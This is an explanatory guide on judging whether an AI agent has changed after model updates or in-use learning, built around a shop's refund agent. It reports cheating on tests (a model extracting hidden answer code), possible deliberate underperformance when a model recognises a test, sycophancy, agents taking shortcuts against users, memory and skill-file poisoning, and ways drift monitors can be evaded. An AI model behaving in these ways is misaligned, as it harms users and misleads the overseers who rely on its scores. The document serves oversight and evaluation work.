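In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The games and available actions were the same in both tests. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

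These are the best scores for each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, still well above its best result with the Standard harness. Going from no reasoning to low reasoning halved the score with the Standard harness but caused no such drop with the Provider Adapter, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences.

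Comparing scores from different harnesses can make an update look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on the same harness is therefore 55 points, and the other 37 come from the change of harness.

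The older model would also have gained from different settings. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI wants benchmarks to use its products' settings. It benefits from higher scores, but those settings are the relevant ones for customers who use them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing models from different providers, and now reports both results.

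*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks. The results contradicted Starace's advance prediction that the harness would matter less as models improved. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, once Starace had excluded attempts affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the gap on those tasks was 6 points. Some of the 28 points may come from differences in tools, because the simplest harness, with which Opus scored lowest, had a different set.

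The benefit of an update can also depend on the harness. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each combination of agent and model. Switching to a larger model helped all three agents on average, but by less than the typical variation between identical runs. Comparing a single run of each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time. One agent gained more than twice as much as the other two, though the difference was unclear on flights from a later year. The shop therefore can't assume that another company's gain from a new model will appear in its own harness.

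### How scoring moves the result

The assessor has to decide how to score attempts that reach the right result by forbidden means. Suppose the old version solves 45 of 100 tasks and never cheats, while the new one solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. The new version scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the assessor discards those attempts. Compared with the old version's 45%, the update looks like a loss under the first rule and a gain under the other two.

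METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

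| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this scoring puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

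The usual rule makes sense for an agent that has to follow instructions, since a refund that the shop's agent obtains by altering the order record is not a success. But a cheating attempt does not show that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, so when measuring capability, it is closer to missing data. Discarding these attempts doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

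Even rare violations can distort results when an assessor looks at the best attempt. In the main comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and these included the seven highest scores. Excluding them hardly changed the spread between the averages. The shop should therefore report the number of violations separately and apply the same rule to both versions, including any old results it has saved.

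### What better elicitation adds

A test under-elicits an agent if the agent performs below its ability on the test. This can affect the score as much as an update does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use that model.

Changes meant to improve a harness can lower the agent's score. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment that added the parts of an improved harness one at a time. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware (software that sits between the model and its tools) by 2.2, but the new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. The shop should therefore test each change it makes in step 3 instead of assuming that a longer prompt is better.

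*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes elicited abilities from a model long after its release. An ability that first appears after an update may therefore have been present in the old version without anyone managing to elicit it. If the new refund agent can read receipts after a week of prompt tuning, the shop should try the tuned prompt on the old version before attributing the ability to the update.

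Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a small set of examples, can reveal more of a model's capabilities than prompts do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked examples recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion weights, but it improved versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights only slightly or made them worse. So little training probably can't teach a model to reason from scratch, which suggests that the larger model already had most of the ability.

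### Whether fine-tuning reveals or creates an ability

Fine-tuning raises a conceptual problem that prompting does not. A prompt is part of the percept history, so changing it does not change the model's function $g$. If a new prompt makes the agent solve a task, $g$ could already solve it, even though the deployed function $f_p$ did not. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so replaces $g$ with another function. If a fine-tuned copy solves a task, that is evidence about the copy, not about the agent customers are using.

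The result does show something about the original program, namely what someone could turn it into. An ability belongs to the potential of a program $l$, for a given budget $B$, if there is a modified program $l'$ such that

$$\mathrm{cost}(l \to l') \le B \quad \text{and} \quad V(l', M, E) = 1$$

where $V$ is 1 if the agent achieves the outcome. The budget is essential. Without it, every program would have every feasible ability, since a developer could overwrite the whole program with a better one.

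Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns in training. Before the model trains on example $i$, they record its loss $\ell_i$, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions. They then subtract the average loss $L$ of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

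$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes/no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question. If one goes from guessing to perfect answers after 10 training examples and the other after 2,000, the first has absorbed about 10 bits and the second about 2,000. Both scored the same before training, but the first probably already had the ability in latent form, while the second had to learn it during training. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

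*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tendencies. An earlier search had found prompts that made one Qwen model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained only 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, and the other two behaviours stayed at 0%. When they trained all the weights, the model learned all three behaviours, so the distinction disappeared. The researchers have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

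The boundary between prompting and fine-tuning is less sharp in theory. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that, with unlimited computing resources and the training examples in its prompt, an unmodified model can approximate its fine-tuned version. An ability gained through fine-tuning would then already belong to $g$, but would appear only with a very long percept history. Real models have limited context windows, so an assessor can't assume that this result applies to them.

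The relevant result depends on who can change the agent. The shop's provider keeps the weights, so customers can't fine-tune the model, and the shop mainly needs to test the function it deploys. A developer who publishes the weights must also consider how others could change the model with a modest budget. In both cases, the assessor should record results from fine-tuned copies separately. Adapting the harness in step 3 also creates a new agent function, but one that the shop can deploy.

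### Saturated, leaked and recognisable tests

A test is saturated when agents score so high that it can no longer show improvement. If the old version solves 195 of the shop's 200 tasks, the new version can solve at most five more. Even a perfect score would not be a significant improvement at the 5% level, because the exact form of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06.

In *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026), an agent's average score rose from 93.83 to 98.75 out of 100 when it received additional instructions. The agent already had full marks on eight of the 16 tasks, so its scores on those could not rise, and one task accounted for more than half of the gain. An agent can also improve a good deal and still fail tasks that are too hard. In Cacioli's comparison of the Llama models, just over half of the questions had all answers right or all wrong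 for both versions.

Astra scores near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, and OpenAI reports a 98% score for it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Such tests can show little further improvement but still detect losses, so the shop should keep its easy tasks and add harder ones. It can also record the effort each task takes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its "max" setting used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the typical human player, and a successor might use even fewer.

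Scores are also misleading if the new version was trained on the test or its solutions. *OpenGameEval* (2026) checks for this with programming tasks in a game engine, of which 38 have published solutions and 46 do not. If newer models had learned the published solutions, they should have improved more on those 38 tasks than on the others. Their average improvement was only 1.0 point greater on those tasks, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.9 points. This is no evidence of contamination, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial effect. The shop's requests are not public, but its provider receives them with every test. If the provider may use them for training, the shop should add new requests for each update.

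An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A test request and a real one are different percept histories unless they match in every detail, so the agent function can assign them different actions. A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, so that its score understates what it can do.

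An update can change how well the agent recognises tests, which would affect the comparison even if its behaviour towards customers stayed the same. The shop can make tests harder to recognise by copying real requests in full, with realistic order numbers and a dummy payment service that responds like the real one. Once the new version is in use, the shop can check whether the agent succeeds as often on real requests as on similar test requests.

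## Monitoring agents that change between releases

The comparisons so far are between an old version and the new one that replaced it on a particular date. An agent that learns in use can also change between releases. If the shop's agent keeps notes on past refunds, it may handle requests in December that it could not handle in June, with no update in between.

### Learning within one agent function

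The definition of an agent function seems at first to exclude changes made by algorithm updates. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) follows Russell and Subramanian in defining an agent as a function $\lambda$ from histories to probability distributions over actions. Since $\lambda$ covers histories of every length, a learning agent keeps the same function throughout, and its abilities grow because its history grows.

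Suppose the refund agent passes customers without an order number to staff until its history contains three cases that staff solved with a name and a date. After that, it uses the name and date to look up the order itself. An assessor who tests a fresh copy will find that the agent can't handle these customers, while one who tests it after the third case will find that it can. Both findings are correct because the agent's function is the same in both tests but its history is different.

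To describe what changes, Abel and colleagues introduce a set of base agents and a learning rule $\sigma$, which selects one of them for each history. The agent then behaves as

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

For a neural network that learns during use, each base agent is one setting of the weights, and the learning rule adjusts the weights. Learning changes which base agent is selected but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

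The observer chooses the base agents. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent in any environment can be described in infinitely many ways as switching between base agents. They call an agent a continual learner only relative to a chosen set of base agents, and only if it never settles on one of them. A monitor who asks whether an agent has stopped changing must therefore first specify what has to stay the same. The shop could specify the weights, the skill files and the contents of the memory.

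An edit from outside is different. If an employee rewrites the agent's notes, the agent no longer behaves as $\lambda$ would after the same history, so a new function has replaced the old one. A monitor should treat the two cases differently for practical reasons:

- After learning, the cause lies in the agent's history. If the shop has saved the starting version and the full history, it can replay them, leave out one experience and see what difference that makes. Earlier tests remain valid for the short histories they covered, but the shop has to repeat them as the history grows.
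- After an outside edit, the history no longer explains the behaviour, and old records describe a different function. The shop needs a log of who changed which file and when, and a comparison on the same tasks before and after.

Confusing the two leads to the wrong repair. Reinstalling the old program does not undo learning if the memory stays in place, and an employee's edit may go unnoticed if everyone assumes the agent learned the new behaviour from customers. One can also treat an edit as a percept, as with the system prompt. This keeps the agent function the same, but the shop then has to include the edit in the recorded history.

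### How deployed agents change

A deployed agent can change in at least five ways without the release of a new model:

| What changes | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Memory | a note that customers who get refunds leave good ratings |
| Skill files (saved procedures) | a procedure for orders without a number |
| Configuration files (role, values and limits) | a line that tells the agent to be generous |
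| Tools | a script that refunds a whole list of orders |
| Weights | training on last week's conversations |

Memory alone can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies it found. In a separate test, access to these strategies lowered the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights were the same. The researchers also gave leading models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In over 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent might offer refunds nobody has requested. The researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand, so the result shows that the models are susceptible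 but doesn't measure how often this happens in use.

A monitor can trace such effects to a single memory by replaying the agent's work. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the state just before an action and runs the agent twice, once unchanged and once with the harmful content of one memory removed. It then compares the two runs by the tool called, its arguments, the order of steps and the outcome. In the paper's example, an airline-booking agent retrieved an odd-looking memory that was harmless and a routine-looking one that contained an attacker's payment address, so reading the memories would have pointed to the wrong one. Running a separate replay for each memory is too slow while a customer waits, so *DriftGuard* uses replays to train a faster model that estimates each memory's risk.

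Skill files can carry behaviour from one task to the next in the same way. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, erased everything between tasks except the skill files. In each of 25 sequences, the agent received nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of these they also did harm during the harmless tasks in the new session. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A monitor that tracked only useful work could report an improvement and miss the harm. All the agents used the same underlying model, so the proportions may differ with other models.

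*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) points out that people, other software and the agent itself can all edit such files. It cites a demonstration by Cisco in which malicious instructions in Claude Code's memory file changed the agent's behaviour across sessions and projects.

Agents can also make or find their own tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which agents create, select, refine and reuse tools. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents produced and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time.

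Some developers now also update a model's weights while it is in use. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, trains its Composer model on interactions with real users and produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. At that pace there could be 1,752 checkpoints a year. Cursor described this system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. For Cursor this is learning, but for a customer each checkpoint is a change made from outside, because it was trained mostly on other people's interactions.

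Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that Google Research has described a method in which a model alternates between use and an offline phase that stores what it learned in its weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model edited its own weights and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions. No independent group seems to have replicated them.

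### Scoring edits to skill files

Because skill files are text, a monitor can examine each edit before the agent uses it. Leshin and colleagues built a method that scores edits automatically for one trait, how strongly a skill directs an agent to seek sensitive data such as passwords. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method has four steps:

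1. Convert the file before and after the edit into lists of numbers, and scale each list to length 1.
2. Subtract the first list from the second, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result $\hat d$.
3. Collect edits with labels from −1 (much more protective of data) to 1 (much more data-seeking), and fit a linear model with weights $w$ and a constant $b$.
4. Score each new edit as $\hat d \cdot w + b$.

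For training and testing, the researchers edited 63 public skills so that each edit clearly raised or lowered the trait. A harmful edit might tell the agent to store any credentials visible in a screen recording, while a protective one might add safeguards against reading credentials. They made both kinds of edit for five skills, which gave 68 edits in all. They labelled some edits themselves and had Claude Opus 4.6 label the rest, then checked and corrected its labels.

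They compared three ways of deciding whether an edit made a skill more or less data-seeking:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 63.2% |
| Trait score | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% |

For each edit, the trait score came from a model fitted to the other 67. The score was wrong for six edits, all with scores close to zero, and its ranking of the edits correlated well with the labels (0.82). With only 68 edits, the true accuracy could be from about 82% to 96%. The keyword rules did poorly partly because they found nothing to match in 14 edits. Such rules also can't reliably distinguish an instruction to collect credentials from a warning not to.

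The study does not establish a false-alarm rate, because every edit raised or lowered the trait on purpose. It included no neutral edits, such as corrected typing errors, although Leshin and colleagues expect nearly all real edits to be benign. GPT-5.4's perfect result therefore does not establish the rate either. The rate matters in practice because harmful edits may be rare. If 10 of 1,000 edits were harmful, and a monitor flagged 91% of the harmful ones and 9% of the others, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 89 false ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the mild cases. Leshin and colleagues suggest using a language model for high-stakes decisions and their own score for frequent checks, because the score is fast to compute and always the same for the same edit.

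They also ran the system on an agent they use as an engineering assistant. The highest score went to an edit that added remote login and virtual machine setup. This is plausible but only a single case. The main test compared scores with labels, not with what agents did after the edits, so a high score is a reason to test the agent's behaviour.

Leshin and colleagues propose tracking a skill over time by adding up the scores of successive edits. The sum could reveal a slow trend that no single edit makes obvious. However, Step 2 discards the size of each edit, so ten small edits in one direction count about ten times as much as one large edit with the same result. If someone makes an edit and then reverses it exactly, the two scores add up to $2b$ instead of zero. The shop can avoid both problems by also comparing the current file directly with the version it first approved.

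### Comparing how often an agent uses each tool

New weights cannot be read as text, and a harmless-looking note may have unexpected effects, so a monitor can watch the agent's actions instead. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents in use, includes a drift indicator that compares the current frequencies of events, such as tool calls, with a baseline.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the baseline shares of the tools and $Q$ the current shares, and let $M$ be the average of the two. Then

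$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The result is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the two versions have no tool in common. Suppose 70% of the refund agent's tool calls used to look up orders, 20% sent messages and 10% paid refunds. Now the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, so $M$ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first sum is

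$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.056$$

The second sum is about 0.044, and half of the total is about 0.05 bits. This looks small, even though the share of refunds has tripled.

The same shift can occur even if the agent has not changed. Suppose it always uses the tools in proportions (0.8, 0.2, 0) for delivery questions and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for refund requests. If refund requests account for a quarter of all tool calls, the overall shares are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If they account for three quarters after Christmas, the shares become (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Wang and colleagues therefore keep a separate "goal-conditioned" baseline for each goal. In this example, the divergence for each goal is zero, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

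Detecting drift this way depends on knowing the agent's goal. An agent that reports its own goals could hide drift by declaring a new one, so MI9 also checks declared goals against behaviour and outside information. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. However, a language model generated the scenarios and the records of behaviour, and the figure covers all six of MI9's components together, so it is not evidence of how well the drift indicator works alone or on real agents.

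A more basic limitation is that an agent can achieve more while using the same tools equally often. The grid agent from earlier is an exact case. If its targets are spread evenly in all directions, each of the four moves makes up a quarter of its moves, whether its planner looks 5 or 10 steps ahead. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, P) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 1 + \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 1 = 0$$

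Yet the number of cells it can reach has risen from 60 to 220. Likewise, a refund agent that gets better at choosing the right order may make as many searches and payments as before.

Counting sequences of calls, such as a payment before a search, catches some changes that counting individual calls misses. The monitor can also compare the values the agent passes to each tool with earlier ones. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares each parameter with its values in five baseline runs, which could reveal a memory that makes the agent refund larger amounts without issuing more refunds. New tools need their own category. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts only tools from its training data, so a run that uses only new tools looks like a run with no calls. None of these additions measures whether the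 agent succeeds at its tasks, so the shop still has to repeat its capability tests.

### Window, threshold and baseline

The monitor has to choose how many recent calls to include. With three tools and a baseline from a very long record, the divergence exceeds about $1.08/n$ bits by chance in 5% of windows of $n$ independent calls. This threshold is 0.054 bits for 20 calls and 0.0054 bits for 200, so the shift in the refund agent's tool calls could be due to chance in the smaller window but would be very unlikely to be in the larger one.

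Longer windows react more slowly. If the agent changes suddenly, a window with half its calls from before the change and half from after has shares of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a divergence of only 0.015 bits. Calls within one conversation depend on one another, so chance variation is larger than the formula gives. The shop can measure this variation by calculating the divergence for many past windows in which the agent and the mix of requests stayed the same.

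A threshold from another system may be useless. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes agent-coordination software that suspends an AI judge if its scores diverge from their reference distribution by more than 0.877. If the shop applied this threshold to its agent's tool use, it would get no alarm even if the agent stopped searching and writing and only paid refunds, because the divergence would be 0.76 bits. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so nothing could trigger the alarm.

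MI9 starts cautiously when it has little data and adjusts its thresholds to past variation, which suits goals for which behaviour normally varies a lot. But if a period of erratic behaviour enters the record, the threshold rises, and later drift has to be larger to trigger an alarm.

The baseline also needs to be renewed from time to time, for example after the shop adds a tool, but a monitor that renews it too often will miss slow drift. Suppose one percentage point of the agent's calls moves from searches to refunds each week. After 20 weeks, the shares have gone from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). With an alarm threshold of 0.01 bits, a monitor that keeps the original baseline raises an alarm in week 8. If the monitor replaces the baseline every week, the divergence never exceeds about 0.0002 bits. At 1,400 calls a week, chance alone often produces larger values, so lowering the threshold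 would not help.

This kind of gradual change occurs in practice. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of training on tasks the models had generated themselves, and found that the share of safe responses gradually fell.

Several systems restrict when a new baseline may take effect. MI9 accepts one only if a change of goal fits a consistent pattern of behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which compares prompts with a set of reference texts, tests a proposed new set alongside the original. *Qualixar OS* resets its references from a separate evaluation set instead of recent traffic. The simplest safeguard for the shop is to keep both a recent baseline, to detect sudden changes, and the one from the last full assessment, to detect slow drift. The shop should replace the older one only after repeating the capability tests and getting someone to approve the new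 behaviour.

### Safety work done before release

Learning in use can also undermine the safety work that developers do before release. At present, developers can make safety training and testing the last steps before they fix a model's weights. If the agent keeps learning, its later experience with users can undo that work. Tests on a fresh copy also reveal less about an agent with months of memories, and nobody can easily simulate those months in advance. Developers who left dangerous information out of the training data may find that the agent learns it in use. An agent that learns from a monitor's verdicts may also learn to avoid detection. Part of this concern is already realistic, as the coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after saving its own strategies.

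Developers can restrict learning to text files, which people can read, limit and delete. This makes monitoring much easier, but readable files can still be unsafe, as the airline agent's routine-looking memory shows. Mao and colleagues tested a safeguard that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. It reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, with almost no loss of usefulness during learning.

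Another reply is that safety work can continue after release. Developers can test snapshots, add regular safety training, and let the agent learn only from outputs that a monitor has approved. Learning could even improve safety, since developers could correct faults soon after they appear. But fully assessing every checkpoint would take substantial resources if a new one arrived every five hours, and a training method that works well for skills may not work as well for restraint.

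The argument is therefore strongest when an agent's weights change without a fixed limit, and weaker when the agent learns only through files that its operator can replace. The shop can restore its approved memory and skill files within minutes, but it can't restore a model's earlier weights after the provider retrains it.

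## Deciding whether an earlier assessment still holds

Once an assessor knows that an agent has changed, they can keep the old assessment, repeat part or all of it, or withdraw the update and go back to the old version. The choice is easier if the assessment lists each claim separately with its evidence, because a change rarely undermines all the claims.

### Which evidence carries over

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the refund agent, while the harness and the payment service stay the same:

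| Claim in the old assessment | Evidence | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than 500 euros a day | limit in the payment service | still holds |
| The log records every payment | test of the payment service | still holds |
| The agent finds orders from a name and a date | test tasks | repeat |
| The agent rarely reveals another customer's data | 3,000 clean trials | repeat |

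The evidence for the first two claims concerns software that the update did not change, and it applies to any agent function. The other two claims rest on samples of the old function's behaviour. Those samples still serve as a baseline, but the assessor can infer little about the new function from them without knowing how the old and new functions are related.

Developers use evidence from earlier models to assess newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with predecessors is reasonable evidence when the new model comes from similar training, but it is weakest when the new model is a large jump from them, which is also when assessors most need it.

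An assessment can also fail when nobody has updated the agent. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict after it emerged that its bioweapon filters had not covered the contractors' conversations. *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the company also raised another risk level from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. An assessor therefore has to recheck claims about safeguards as well as the agent.

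Keeping the old assessment is reasonable if the change can't affect anything its claims depend on. Repeating only part of it requires someone who can say what changed, as with the grid agent's planner. If the provider has retrained the model and describes the update only by a version name, the shop should repeat every test of the agent's behaviour. Withdrawing the new version makes sense if it fails at something important, the old version still runs, and the old version's own faults are tolerable.

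### Staged release

An assessor does not have to finish all this work before anyone uses the new version. In a staged release, each step exposes the agent to more realistic conditions:

1. Screen the new version against the old one, for example by checking that it calls tools in the expected format and asks for no wider permissions.
2. Run it in a sandbox, such as a copy of the order system with a dummy payment service.
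3. Run it in shadow mode, where it receives real messages alongside the old version, but only the old version's replies and payments take effect.
4. Activate it for a small share of customers.
5. Monitor it while that share grows.
6. Roll back to the old version if a serious problem appears.

A sandbox test is useful only to the extent that the sandbox resembles real use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of a test in a learned simulator depends on whether the simulator covers the conditions of use and is sufficiently independent of the system under test.

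Shadow mode runs the new version on real requests, but it shows how the new version would handle a conversation only until the two versions first choose different actions. Suppose the old version asks a customer for an order number, while the new one would have searched by name. The customer answers the old version's question, and from then on the new version receives a percept history that its own actions would not have produced. The shop can compare how both versions respond to that history, but it can't see how the new version's conversation would have ended.

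Limited activation closes this gap but takes time. If the shop sends 5% of its 2,000 daily conversations to the new version, it gets 100 trials a day. It needs 30 days without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%.

Rolling back restores the agent but does not recover refunds it has already paid. If the new version wrote notes to the agent's memory, the shop has to restore the memory too.

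### A trial on a simulated robot arm

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a staged release system for a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each of these skills is a separate module, and the agent that calls the modules stays fixed. Before activation, the system checks whether:

- the agent can still call the new module
- the existing rules on permissions still cover what the module can do
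- its behaviour, including retries and anomalies, stays close to the old module's
- the arm can still recover if the module fails

The last check can matter even when performance improves. In one of the paper's examples, a new grasping module grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. The new module succeeds more often, and every grasp stays within the force limit, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

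The researchers created 14 upgrades for each of the three skills, six sound and eight faulty. Screening accepted all 18 sound upgrades and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. However, the same upgrades received the same scores for all three skills, so the test contained only eight different faults, and screening caught six of them. The researchers designed the faults to violate the four checks, which they acknowledge may make the checks look more effective than they are.

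The tests ran in simulation, without a real arm. The testbed uses the physics simulator PyBullet, but according to the paper's timing figures, the screening test ran in a separate, much faster simulation, where all 42 upgrades took 2.7 milliseconds. The result therefore shows that the checks can separate planted faults from sound upgrades, but it gives little idea of how often they would catch a fault that arose by accident in training.

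The six faulty upgrades that passed were two borderline faults, repeated for each skill. One raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just below the threshold of 0.05, and the other slightly weakened recovery. Qin and colleagues write that later stages caught them, but don't say which stage caught which. This matters because monitoring starts only after activation, so any faulty upgrade it catches has already been in use. Their table for the complete system still gives a detection rate of 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that later stages caught the rest.

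Stricter screening might have caught the faulty upgrades earlier. With all thresholds 10% higher, the system blocked all 24 faulty upgrades and still accepted the sound ones, while with thresholds 10% lower it blocked only nine. But in another experiment, which compared rules for simulation, a real robot and a workspace shared with people, the system caught every faulty upgrade and had a "false-accept rate" of 54% to 64%. The explanation in the text suggests that this figure is the share of sound upgrades that the system rejected.

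The researchers also compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, with 15 runs of each:

| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success in the last round | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the last round | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Staged release prevented the unsafe activations. The paper also concludes that staged release keeps most of the benefit of upgrading, but the average gains don't support that. Immediate upgrades raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points and staged ones by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Success rates varied so widely between runs that this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

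The later stages were useful in these tests. Of the problems found before activation, 40% appeared only in shadow mode, although its "live" inputs were also simulated. When the researchers disturbed the arm's sensors or movements after activation, rollback restored safe operation in only 79.6% of attempts, even though the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. That is impossible with a real arm that is holding an object.

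### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already had several such stages in its release process when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It still had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

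The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and it chose to rely on the results.

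OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In the notation used earlier, the new prompt changed $f_p$ within hours, while replacing $g$ took another day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account adds that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Evidence about the individual changes therefore did not apply to the combined update.

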